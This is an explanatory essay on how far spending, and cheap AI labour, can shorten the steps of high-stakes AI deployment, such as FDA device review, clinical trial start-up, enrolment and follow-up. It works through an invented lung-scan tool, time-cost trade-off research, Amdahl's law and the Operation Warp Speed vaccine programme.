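# Which Steps in AI Deployment Cannot Be Sped Up by Spending

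## The steps between a working AI system and its use, and what money can do to each

AI deployment is the work of bringing an AI system out of the laboratory and into use. For much software this takes an afternoon, because a company can post a new model and anyone with an account can try it. Deployment is slower where an error can kill or injure someone, or cause a large legal or financial loss, because somebody usually has to approve the use first and wants evidence. A hospital does not start using a diagnostic program just because the developer reports good results, and an airline cannot carry passengers in an aircraft whose design no aviation authority has approved. These high-stakes uses are found in medicine, transport, energy, government and war. The steps between a working system and its use in these fields are trials, certification, regulatory review, standards, payment decisions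 and purchasing.

Spending more shortens some of these steps, while others take the same calendar time regardless. The difference matters for forecasts about AI because AI makes many kinds of work cheaper. Cheap, fast AI labour should shorten delays that consist of work, but it does very little, at least directly, to shorten the wait for a patient to get better or worse.

A Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI as a "normal technology", which argues that AI spreads slowly wherever safety is at stake, distinguishes invention from innovation. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation is the development of products that use them. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, until firms, institutions and households use the technology routinely.

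In debates about advanced AI, "takeoff speed" can mean how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability, or how quickly it goes from that same level to a far greater effect on the economy. These speeds can differ. For example, AI systems could surpass every human radiologist within a few months, but hospitals could take years to start using them. Approval times mostly affect takeoff in the economic sense.

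### One diagnostic tool, from prototype to routine use

Suppose a small American company has built a program that reads chest CT scans and estimates the chance that a nodule, a small lump in the lung, is cancer. The program works well on the company's own collection of scans. The company, the program and the durations in this example are invented, but the regulator is the real Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees drugs and medical devices in the US.

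The company first needs evidence that will persuade outsiders. It must test the program on new patients, at hospitals that did not supply its training data, and find out which nodules became cancer. The company writes a study plan, gets approval from ethics committees, signs up hospitals, recruits patients, scans them and waits. Some nodules start to grow only after a year or more, so the company follows each patient for 21 months. This example is fairly demanding. A developer with a smaller claim, such as that the program marks every nodule visible on today's scan, could compare its results with radiologists' readings immediately. Developers also differ in how much evidence they bring. Siontis and colleagues reviewed 903 AI devices and found gaps in the study data behind them, as reported by the regulatory-affairs society RAPS (2025).

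The company then turns its study into an application, most likely for a 510(k), the US route for a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. De Novo is the route for low- to moderate-risk devices with no such predecessor. Of 1,430 AI devices on the FDA's public list at the end of 2025, 1,376 came through 510(k), according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

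Then the FDA reviews the file, and from here on it matters how time is counted. According to the FDA's *510(k) Submission Process*, the agency first checks that the company has paid the fee and sent a valid electronic file. Within 60 calendar days of receiving the file, the lead reviewer should tell the company either that the remaining questions can be settled by phone and email while the review continues, or that it must supply additional information, in which case the file goes on hold. The company then has 180 calendar days to answer in full, with no extensions. If it misses that deadline, the FDA treats the application as withdrawn and the company has to submit a new one.

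The FDA's goal is to decide within 90 "FDA days", which run from receipt of the file to the decision, excluding days when the file is on hold for additional information. A file that the FDA has for 85 days and the company has for 150 therefore takes 85 FDA days, within the goal, but 235 calendar days. Comparing one country's review clock with another country's calendar time is therefore misleading. For applications from fiscal year 2024, the FDA had met 14 of its review goals by September 2025 but missed the 510(k) goal for total time, which it shares with industry. In the first half of 2026, clearance took about 156 days on average, apparently including time on hold, according to a count by the investment bank BTIG, reported by MedTech Dive.

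Once the program is cleared, the company can sell it, but an insurer or a public health programme still has to decide whether to cover its use, and at what price. Each hospital then goes through its own purchasing process. Radiologists try the program, the computing department checks its security, lawyers read the contract, and a public hospital may have to invite competing bids. Finally, technicians connect the program to the scanners and patient records, and radiologists learn when to rely on it and when to overrule it. The clock in this invented example starts when the prototype works on the company's own scans and stops when radiologists at the first hospital use the program every day on ordinary patients.

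Several of these steps are serial, meaning they cannot begin until an earlier one has finished. The longest chain of dependent steps, called the critical path, sets the project's total time. The most common way to waste money on speed is to spend it on steps outside the critical path. For example, if a team writes the user manual during the 21 months of follow-up, doubling that team would finish the manual sooner, but the program would still reach hospitals on the same day.

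### Three ways to buy time

The simplest way is to add parallel capacity. If the study needs 600 patients and one hospital can recruit ten a month, recruitment takes five years. Twenty such hospitals finish in three months. Much of the apparent speed of automated science comes from running work in parallel. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) describes a chemistry robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, sixteen at a time, about forty times as fast as a person who needs half a day for each. Each batch of sixteen took roughly four and a half hours, so the individual experiment hardly got faster. The robot saved time mostly by running many experiments at once and working around the clock.

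Adding parallel capacity also adds communication, since people who share a task have to talk to each other. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper about human effort in AI-assisted work, cites Brooks's law, under which adding people to a late project increases communication overhead quadratically. Five people form 10 pairs, and twenty form 190. Using twenty hospitals likewise means negotiating twenty contracts and having twenty places where staff could scan a patient incorrectly.

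Another way to save time is to start a later step before the earlier one has succeeded. The company can draft its FDA application while patients are still in follow-up. Say the draft takes four months and costs $500,000, and the study has a 70% chance of success. If the company waits for the result, it spends the money only when the study succeeds, which comes to $350,000 on average. If it doesn't wait, it always spends $500,000. Saving the four months therefore costs an extra $150,000 on average, which is probably worth it for a product expected to sell well. But this works only for steps the company was delaying out of caution. It cannot analyse results that do not exist yet or lawfully sell the program before clearance.

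Finally, money can buy a different method. Hospitals keep old scans of patients whose later history is on record. Testing on those archives would replace 21 months of follow-up with weeks of computing, saving more time than extra capacity or overlap could. Even a duration that seems fixed by physics can depend on the method. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated materials laboratory that cut sintering, the heating of powder into a solid, from between two and six hours to ten minutes.

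Tests on archived records can also mislead, though. Epic, a supplier of hospital records software, had a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when Epic validated it internally, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recounts that one of the program's inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. The stored records therefore included evidence of the diagnosis the program was meant to predict, and on a live ward that evidence would come too late to be useful. A company can pay for a test on archived records, but the FDA decides whether that test is enough and, with such cases in mind, may still want a study on new patients.

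### Five causes of delay

Whether any of this helps depends on why a step takes as long as it does. Five causes account for most of the time, and several often affect the same step.

The company spends its 21 months waiting to see which patients' nodules grow. Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led. One described a study that measures an effect three months after an intervention, and hiring more staff cannot shorten that wait. Another said that taking blood samples from 200 people needs a definite time, which seems much less certain. Enough clinics could collect all 200 samples in a day, unless the right people are hard to find. People working on a project can easily mistake the pace of their current staff for a fixed limit.

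A queue is a wait for somebody's attention. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that peer review of scientific papers took 17 weeks in one study, though reviewers spend only about six hours on a paper in each round. For most of the 17 weeks, the manuscript must be waiting for someone to get to it or to answer an email. Ethics approval, for which they report averages of 50 to 138 days, presumably involves much of the same waiting. Adding capacity shortens queues more than it shortens any other delay on the path, but the money has to go to the organisation with the queue, because a developer can't shorten it by hiring more of its own staff.

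Review also includes the hours a reviewer spends reading the file, checking the statistics and writing questions. These hours are hard to measure because recorded durations also reflect deadlines. For premarket approval, the stricter US route for the riskiest devices, the FDA aims to give its first substantive response within 90 FDA days. The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) reports that, for applications from fiscal year 2024, the 20th percentile was 88 days and the 80th was 90. Applications surely differ in difficulty by more than two days, so reviewers probably plan their weeks around the deadline, which would make the 90 days an unknown mixture of waiting and work.

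The applicant works on the file before submitting it and again during the review, when the file is on hold while the company runs an extra analysis. Outsiders tend to blame the regulator for the delay during the hold. AI should save the most time on the applicant's work, since much of it is writing documents and analysing data. In the same survey, four of the eight researchers found even a hundredfold acceleration of manuscript preparation plausible, while seven thought the assumed twenty-five-fold acceleration of laboratory work too high. Eight people is a small sample, but it makes sense that AI would speed up writing more than laboratory work.

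The remaining cause is a minimum waiting period required by law, such as one for public comment or competing bids. The FDA's 90-day goal is a maximum, so it doesn't prevent the agency from deciding on day 20. People often confuse the two and say that a review "takes 90 days by law", which wrongly attributes a backlog to a legal requirement.

The table splits the invented tool's 60 months by step and by cause. The numbers are made up to illustrate the arithmetic. Recruitment counts as the applicant's work because adding hospitals would shorten it.

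| Step (months) | Events | Queue | Reviewer's work | Applicant's or hospital's work | Legal interval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 21 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 34 |
| Application | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Review | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Payment | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Purchase | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| All steps | 21 | 11 | 3 | 22 | 3 | 60 |

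Fixed time is the part of a step that added money, staff or computing cannot shorten under current rules and methods. Here it is 24 months, made up of 21 months of events and 3 months of legal intervals. Spending can shorten the other 36 months, but 14 of those are queues and reading time for the people who decide, which the company's own spending cannot shorten.

### What it costs to go faster

For the part that money can shorten, the time-cost curve describes how a project's cost depends on how fast it is done. The usual assumption is that finishing sooner costs more, and that each additional week saved costs more than the last.

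Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, call this effect time compression diseconomies, meaning that achieving the same result in less time costs more in total. They introduce it with a joke in which a British lord tells an American visitor that a lawn like his needs good soil, good seed, regular watering and mowing, and five centuries of upkeep. They attribute the effect to diminishing returns. If every input except time doubles, output less than doubles. A student in a one-year MBA may not learn as much as a student in a two-year one, even with twice the teaching per month. A crash research programme typically yields less than one that spends the same money over a longer period.

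Dierickx and Cool explain why firms find it hard to copy each other. They do not discuss regulators, but some of their argument also applies to AI deployment. They distinguish flows, which a firm can change overnight, from stocks, which build up only through steady flows over time, like water in a bath. Their examples of stocks include skills specific to a firm and the trust of its customers. A hospital's experience with a diagnostic program looks like such a stock. Dierickx and Cool also caution that many processes of accumulation do not show these properties at all, a point later writers tend to omit.

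There is a second route to the same curve, and it does not need diminishing returns. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, considers a technical problem with several possible solutions, none of them a safe bet. Each approach costs M, takes one period and succeeds with probability p. One success is enough. With ten approaches and p = 0.2, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89, in whatever order the team tries them. But a team that tries them one at a time can stop at the first success, while a team that tries all ten at once has already paid for all ten. Scherer's formulas give these averages:

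| Approaches per period | Longest possible time (periods) | Expected time (periods) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.46 | 4.46 M |
| 2 | 5 | 2.48 | 4.96 M |
| 5 | 2 | 1.33 | 6.64 M |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 10.00 M |

Cutting the time from 4.46 periods to 2.48 costs only half an M, but cutting the last third of a period costs 3.36 M. A team that starts every approach before any has finished pays for work that waiting a little would have shown to be unnecessary, and it can't learn from early failures.

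Scherer also found that rushing raises the cost by a larger factor when a team needs to be surer of success, which matters especially for high-stakes use. Doing everything in one period cost about 1.4 times as much as spreading it over 25 periods for a team that accepted a 50% chance of overall success, and about 4.3 times as much for a team that wanted 99%.

Older measurements of real projects broadly agree with this picture, but not all measurements do. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) studied the shape of the curve for 29 product innovations. David Teece's 1977 article *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* covered twenty projects in which firms set up plants abroad with American technology. It found that faster projects cost more, especially when nobody had yet commercialised the technology and when the project was large.

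Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, found nearly the opposite in a much larger sample of 459 oil and gas investment projects worldwide from 1997 to 2010. About 88% of the projects would have cost less if the firm had done them faster, and only 12% showed time compression diseconomies. On average, a firm could have saved $6.3 million per project by building up its assets one month sooner.

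The two findings can be reconciled because a project has some costs that grow with every month it lasts (wages, rent, idle equipment) and others that grow with haste (overtime, duplicated work, mistakes). If a project's total cost in millions of dollars is t + 400/t, where t is its length in months, it is cheapest at 20 months, at $40 million. A firm that takes 30 months pays $43.3 million and would save money by speeding up, as Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida found for most of their firms. A firm that finishes in 3 months pays about $136 million. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida read their result as a sign that firms are inefficient with time. They dispute that diseconomies are as common as the literature assumed, but not that they exist.

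So the result is good evidence of slack in ordinary projects, but weaker evidence about approvals. An oil company building a platform controls the crews and the schedule, and it pays for every wasted month, so it keeps the savings when it removes waste. A developer waiting for the FDA controls neither. Delay hurts patients and loses the developer sales, but the agency whose budget could shorten the queue gains no revenue from a quick decision. The savings from finishing a month sooner also don't show what it would cost to do a project in a tenth of the time, which is the kind of speedup that comes up in forecasts about AI. Nor does efficiency in construction help when a step requires waiting for events to occur.

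Where the oil and gas result probably does apply is to the applicant's own work, which makes up 22 of the invented tool's 60 months. A company that takes ten months to design a study, sign up hospitals and recruit may well be able to do it in six and spend less. (Teece's steeper costs for untried technology pull the other way, and most AI tools are untried.)

### The limit on acceleration

However cheap speed becomes, fixed time sets a limit. Suppose a project takes a total time T, of which a share s is fixed, and suppose somebody cuts all the rest by a factor k. The fixed part still takes sT. The rest now takes (1 − s)T/k. Old time divided by new time gives the speed-up:

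speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

As k grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. This is Amdahl's law, which comes from a 1967 argument that if part of a program has to run in sequence, extra processors speed up only the rest. *The Novelty Bottleneck* applies the same formula to people working with AI agents, with the agents in place of the processors.

For the invented tool, T is 60 months and 24 of them are fixed, so s = 0.4.

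| Factor k on the other 36 months | Total time (months) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 42.0 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 27.6 | 2.17 |
| 100 | 24.4 | 2.46 |
| No limit | 24.0 | 2.50 |

If every step that money can speed up ran ten times faster, the whole project would be a little over twice as fast. It would then take 27.6 months, of which 24 are fixed, so further spending could save at most another 3.6 months.

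A project can speed up much more when a smaller share of its time is fixed. Hebenstreit and colleagues model an imaginary three-year biomedical project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months of laboratory work, including 3 months of biological waiting that cannot be shortened. They assume future AI does the mental work a hundred times as fast and the rest of the laboratory work twenty-five times as fast. The project then takes 3.6 months instead of 36, and the fixed share rises from 8% to 83%. If only the mental work speeds up, the project still takes 12.2 months, nearly all of it in the laboratory. Their acceleration factors come from the best results in particular settings, so 3.6 months is optimistic even for the stages the model covers. The model also ends at publication, leaving out regulators, insurers and hospitals, which is one reason its fixed share is so much smaller than the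 diagnostic tool's.

The formula assumes that the steps follow one another. If fixed intervals can overlap, the minimum time is the fixed time on the critical path, which may be less than the sum of all the intervals. If the insurer could hold its two-month public comment period during patient follow-up, the minimum time for the tool would drop from 24 months to 22.

The limit also applies to each product separately. Gustafson's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* discusses alongside Amdahl's, says that extra capacity can be used to do more work in the same time instead of the same work in less time. A company with cheap AI labour could put thirty diagnostic tools into follow-up at once. Each would still need its 24 months, but thirty would finish in that time instead of one. The number of approved devices could therefore rise even if each one took as long as before.

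Apart from physical laws, "fixed" limits are fixed only under current rules and methods. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, discusses what very capable AI could do. He writes that a large project such as a cure for cancer may have an "irreducible minimum" of time, because experiments on cells and animals can go only as fast as the biology allows and many have to follow one another. But he expects many such constraints to loosen over time. AI might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or help reform the clinical trial system.

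Changing a rule can save more time than any amount of spending. If the FDA accepted 12 months of follow-up for the lung program instead of 21, the program would take 51 months instead of 60, with no extra spending. With the tenfold acceleration of everything else, it would take 18.6 months, well under the 24-month minimum that applied under the old rule even with unlimited money. But the study would miss any cancer that starts to grow only after the twelfth month, and finding those cancers was the reason for the 21-month follow-up.

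## Waiting for outcomes: clinical trials and follow-up

The hypothetical lung program spent 21 of its 60 months waiting to see which nodules would grow. US law has required companies to register most drug trials publicly since the end of 2007, and these records show how long such waits are in practice. Many hopes for AI in medicine also concern new drugs, which have to go through trials in people no matter how quickly they are designed.

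Clinical trials normally have three phases. Phase I tests for early side effects, usually in fewer than 100 healthy volunteers. Phase II tests dozens to hundreds of people for signs that the drug works, and phase III tests the drug on hundreds to thousands.

People often confuse the length of one clinical trial with the length of the whole series. Applied Clinical Trials' *Applying Pre-Pandemic Benchmarks to Assess Future Speed Strategies* (2020) gives averages from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development for drugs that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2018. A single trial lasted 14.8 months in phase I, 30 months in phase II and 28.5 months in phase III. The whole series lasted 89.8 months, from the company's application to start testing in people until it submitted the finished file to the FDA. OpenAI's figure of "nearly 7.5 years" for trials matches those 89.8 months, so it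 describes the whole series.

The three single trials add up to 73.3 months, which leaves about 16 months when, on average, no trial was running. This estimate is rough, since trials can overlap and a drug may need several in one phase. Companies presumably spend the gaps reading results, planning the next trial and raising money, all of which they could do faster. But the intervals between trials grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Development from phase I to approval took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to the institute's figures as reported by Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

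### Where the months go

A trial begins with start-up, the time hospitals need to get ready. *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance* (Goyal, Schibler and colleagues, 2021) measured start-up in nine large heart trials, from the day a site received the final study plan to the day it enrolled its first participant. The median was 255 days. The fastest tenth of sites had a median of 106 days in the same trials, so most of the 255 days can't be an unavoidable minimum. An ethics committee has to approve the study and lawyers have to agree on a contract, and many hospitals do one after the other to avoid wasting work if the study falls through. Sites that used a central ethics committee started in a median of 199 days, against 287 for sites that used a local one. Countries differ even more. In one multinational trial, the median time from ethics approval to start was 41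 days in the Netherlands and 232 in Canada, according to *Central coordination as an alternative for local coordination*.

Better organisation seems to shorten trial start-up. In *Accelerating start-up cycles in investigator-initiated multicenter clinical trials*, Hillery, Majkowski and colleagues (2025) measured how long 308 sites in 13 trials took to be cleared to begin enrolling. Sites with a fixed sequence of tasks, a dedicated coordinator and tracking software took a median of 133 days. Sites without the coordinator took 191 days, and those without the fixed sequence took 277. Every site had the software, so the software alone was evidently not enough. But nobody assigned these methods at random, and two of the fastest group's six trials were for Covid-19 treatments, which were already urgent.

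Enrolment usually takes longer than start-up, and spending more has done disappointingly little to shorten it. *Changes in key recruitment performance metrics from 2008–2019* (Brøgger-Mikkelsen, Zibert and colleagues, 2022) compared company-sponsored phase III trials over twelve years. Median enrolment lasted 13 months in trials that finished in 2008–2011 and 18 months in those that finished in 2016–2019, although the median number of sites rose from 51 to 64. Enrolment per site fell from about 0.6 participants a month to about 0.4. Trials increasingly require narrowly defined groups of patients, and enrolment would probably have been even slower with fewer sites. Choosing sites better might help more than adding them, since the paper cites a study of 105 trials in which 22% of sites enrolled nobody. Software that searches patient records could help with that choice.

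More recent figures don't show much improvement. Median enrolment took more than 16 months in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026). This is partly because cancer trials, which are slow, made up more of the total, even though their enrolment got faster that year. *Benchmarking Site Activation and Patient Enrollment* (2024) found that most studies enrolled more people than planned, in less time than expected, but this may only mean that sponsors have learned to plan for delay.

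Follow-up comes next, and its length depends mainly on the disease. *Predicting clinical trial duration via statistical and machine learning models* (Cho, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers 90,366 trials, each timed from its start to its reported end or primary completion date. Phase III trials averaged 14.8 months for vaccines, 22.1 for infectious diseases and 58.6 for cancer. Cho and colleagues also found that recent trials appear much shorter than older ones, but warn that this is partly because many of the long trials that began in recent years had not finished when the data were collected. These trials are censored, meaning that only their minimum duration is known.

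Analysis has the least time to save, though AI should help most there. CenterWatch's *Trend of Longer Trial Timelines is Likely to Continue* reports Tufts averages of 854 days to run a pivotal trial (one meant to support approval) and 36 days after the last patient's last visit, presumably until the sponsor closes the database to changes. Even instant data handling would save only those 36 days out of nearly 900.

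| Part of the trial | Clock | Measured time | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Site receives study plan, to first participant | Median 255 days (Goyal and colleagues) | Organisation, central ethics review, more contract staff |
| Enrolment | First participant to last | Median 18 months (Brøgger-Mikkelsen and colleagues) | More or better sites, software that finds patients, looser entry criteria |
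| Follow-up | Last participant joins, to last visit | About 10 months, by subtracting enrolment from a median trial of 28 months | More participants if outcomes are rare; neither money nor software if they are late |
| Closing the data | Last visit, to closed database | Average 36 days (CenterWatch) | Software |

### Rare outcomes and late outcomes

Many trials end when enough events have happened, such as infections, fractures or deaths. If everybody joins at the start and the risk stays constant, the time needed is roughly

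months = events needed / (participants × event rate per month)

Suppose a vaccine trial needs 150 cases of the disease, and 0.5% of participants fall ill each month, averaged over the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. With 3,000 participants, there are 15 cases a month, so the trial takes ten months. With 30,000, there are 150 cases a month, so it takes one month. In this situation, the sponsor can shorten the trial by paying for more participants.

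Gradual enrolment reduces the time saved by paying for more participants. If 1,000 people join each month, then after t months they have contributed 1,000 × t²/2 person-months of observation, because the first have been in the trial for t months and the latest for almost none. At a rate of 0.5% per month, 150 cases require 30,000 person-months, which takes 7.7 months. Recruiting four times as many people each month only halves that time, to 3.9 months.

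Phase III trials for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, according to Teslo's 2026 essay for Asimov Press, *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. Fractures are infrequent even among people at high risk, so it takes years to record enough of them. In principle, a trial could follow 30,000 people for one year instead of 10,000 for three and record about as many fractures, but this would work only if the drug protects bones that quickly. Few companies want to pay even for the slower version, and Teslo counts only two osteoporosis drugs left in late-stage development.

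The formula fails completely when the outcome is late instead of rare. Suppose a drug's benefit, or its harm, first appears 24 months after treatment starts, and then at the same 0.5% a month:

| Participants | Months needed if events start at once | Months needed if events start after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10 | 34 |
| 30,000 | 1 | 25 |
| 300,000 | 0.1 | 24.1 |

The first tenfold increase in participants saves nine months, and the next saves less than one month. A six-month trial would detect none of these events even if it enrolled everyone in the country. Trials of anti-ageing drugs are the extreme case, since showing an effect on lifespan could take decades.

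### Operation Warp Speed

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best test of what money can do to a trial. Operation Warp Speed was the US government's programme to speed them up, and it had obligated about $13 billion for development, manufacturing and distribution by the end of 2020, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the US Congress's auditors. Before the pandemic, phase III vaccine trials alone usually took around three years, by Tufts' reckoning. (Cho and colleagues' average of 14.8 months is much lower, perhaps because it includes many smaller vaccine studies.)

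The first Covid-19 vaccine authorised in the US took 336 days, from 10 January 2020, when Chinese virologists published the virus's genetic sequence, to 11 December, when the FDA authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine for emergency use. Moderna began its phase I trial on 16 March. Both vaccines entered large phase III trials on 27 July, 137 days before the FDA authorised the first one.

Most of the time saved came from overlapping steps. Every company that had started phase III by January 2021 did so before completing phase I, but after collecting early safety data. At least half of the six companies started testing in people before finishing certain animal studies. GAO reports that one company took three weeks to review phase II data before starting phase III, a step that might normally take it six months. The FDA reviewed parts of each application as they arrived instead of waiting for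 the complete file.

Manufacturing also started before anyone knew which vaccines worked. The government supported six candidates, two for each of three technologies, and agreed to buy doses in advance. The US health department's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* lists $1.6 billion for manufacturing Novavax's vaccine and about $2 billion for developing and manufacturing Sanofi and GSK's. At the end of January 2021, neither vaccine had authorisation, and Sanofi and GSK had not begun phase III. Trying several approaches at once added this expense, as in Scherer's arithmetic.

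HHS said this increased the financial risk but not the risk with the product. That seems mostly right, though the hurry affected the product in small ways. One company told GAO that it had no time to find the lowest effective dose and might be giving people more vaccine than they needed.

Pfizer's two doses were 21 days apart, and the FDA's decision rested on a median of about two months' follow-up for side effects. Together these took about 82 of the 137 days, and more money could not have shortened them without changing the dosing or the evidence the FDA wanted. That left about 55 days to enrol the first half of the participants, prepare the file and finish the review.

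The FDA had already cut the follow-up it required to two months. A full licence typically requires at least six months of safety data after the last dose, which would have delayed the decision until at least April 2021. According to GAO, the FDA considered a shorter wait acceptable because most side effects of vaccines appear within a month and a half. But two months of follow-up could not show how long protection would last, so the trials continued after authorisation to find out.

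Manufacturing was "squarely on the critical path" in autumn 2020 because the application needed data from test batches, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (de Notaristefani, 2022), an account by the retired pharmaceutical executive who coordinated manufacturing. The army helped with building and transport, and the government could give its suppliers' orders priority. Choosing, hiring and training staff was the hardest thing to speed up. Because of shortages, supplies that used to ship within a week took 4 to 12 weeks. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March, though de Notaristefani reports that they met that target.

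All this would be difficult to repeat for an ordinary drug. The virus was widespread, with over 26 million cases recorded in the US by early February 2021. With a tenth of the infections, the same trial would have needed ten times as long to collect its cases. Volunteers were plentiful too. Johnson & Johnson planned to enrol up to 60,000 people at nearly 215 sites, or about 280 per site, while the ordinary phase III trials in Brøgger-Mikkelsen and colleagues' data enrolled about six per site. The companies were also building on years of earlier work, and one had more than ten previous animal safety studies of vaccines made with the same technology. Governments also very rarely commit to buying 100 million doses of a product before they know whether it works.

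Companies could more easily repeat the overlap between phases for any product valuable enough to justify the risk of starting a trial they may have to abandon.

### Does a better drug get a faster trial?

Amodei's forecast for biology goes far beyond Warp Speed. In a passage quoted in Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, he predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. His argument is mainly about discovery. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Amodei concludes that a shortage of talent holds back discovery.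 He thinks most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so very capable AI systems could work on many at once.

Amodei was more specific about trials in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. As Teslo quotes the exchange, Patel said that most trials fail because the drug does not work, and Amodei replied that with better drugs, trials might take one year. Amodei also worried that AI would produce drugs faster than the approval process could handle them, and said today's rules were designed for drugs that "barely work".

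Teslo objects that this confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. About 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed. AI might raise that figure a lot, but sponsors would still have to recruit patients and wait for outcomes. Her best example is osteoporosis, for which researchers have an unusually good way to test drugs in rats. Phase III trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with 57.8% across all diseases, but they still take three to five years.

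The distinction is correct, but i​t leaves out how much a more effective drug can shorten a trial. For a trial that compares two equal groups, with the usual 5% false-positive rate and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, a standard approximation is

events needed ≈ 42 / (ln h)²

where h is the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate without it. A drug that cuts the rate by a fifth (h = 0.8) needs about 844 events. A drug that halves it (h = 0.5) needs about 88. At 15 events a month, that is 56 months against 6. So if AI produces drugs that work much better, and not just drugs that are more likely to work a little, Amodei's one-year trial becomes plausible for diseases in which events come quickly. It remains implausible for slow ones, and regulators may want longer safety data anyway.

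A higher chance of success can also bring a treatment sooner without making any trial faster. Suppose companies try drugs for a disease one at a time, and a failure takes three years while a success takes eight and a half. With a 10% chance of success, companies average nine failures before the first success, so patients wait about 35 years. With a 50% chance, they average one failure, and patients wait about 11 and a half years. Real companies try several drugs at once, which makes the difference smaller.

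Trial times still make Amodei's five to ten years very hard to meet, at least if progress means treatments that patients can get. At the Tufts average of 7.5 years, a drug that entered trials in year three would reach the FDA around the end of year ten. There might be a great many such drugs, but most would have been designed before anyone had seen how the others did in people. Teslo thinks this matters for AI systems too, because they learn mainly from experiments on cells and animals, and only trials can supply good data on humans.

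Both want to change the rules. Teslo would copy Australia, where most early trials need approval from an ethics committee but only a notification to the regulator. She reports that sites there can start giving patients drugs about twice as fast as in the US, although her evidence is informal interviews with people in the industry.

Hebenstreit and colleagues tried to estimate how much AI could speed up the earlier, laboratory part of the process. They collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. Most were either below threefold or much higher (above tenfold for laboratory work and above fiftyfold for mental work). They therefore modelled a modest case, in which current AI makes everything except biological waiting twice as fast, alongside the extreme case described earlier. In the modest case, their three-year project takes 19.5 months. In their survey of researchers, all seven who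 answered the question thought a hundredfold speed-up of experimental design was too high, and all eight considered the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools at least a moderate limit. But they deliberately kept today's research methods and did not consider replacing experiments with simulations, so their results can't rule out the larger changes that Amodei has in mind.

Even a large speedup in the laboratory can leave most of a drug's development time unchanged. One company reported using AI to get from discovery to a candidate drug for pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 18 months instead of at least five or six years. If the old figure is taken as 5.5 years, and clinical development takes the average 7.5 years and FDA review about one, the total falls from 14 years to 10, not counting any work between choosing the candidate and starting trials. The whole process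 is then only 1.4 times as fast, although the laboratory stage is more than three times as fast.

So far, trial data show AI improving the odds of success but not the speed. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies succeeded in phase I over the latest three years, substantially more than comparable programmes without AI. In phase II they did about as well as the others, and too few had completed phase III to draw conclusions. Most of them used AI to design a molecule against an already known target. The group is small, and phase I mostly tests safety, so a drug can pass it without being effective. Still, if AI were only getting weak drugs through phase I, the AI-enabled programmes should have failed more often than the others in phase II, and they did not.

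### Measuring something sooner

The other way to shorten follow-up is to measure a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory value or other intermediate result that changes earlier and stands in for the outcome patients care about. Bone density can stand in for fractures, for example, and tumour size for survival. If bone density responds within a year and fractures take four, using bone density shortens follow-up by three years, whatever the trial's budget.

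Waiting for outcomes also changes which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research. The FDA accepted surrogates for about 92% of approvals in blood cancers but only about half in solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The study estimated that getting a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by between 7% and 23%.

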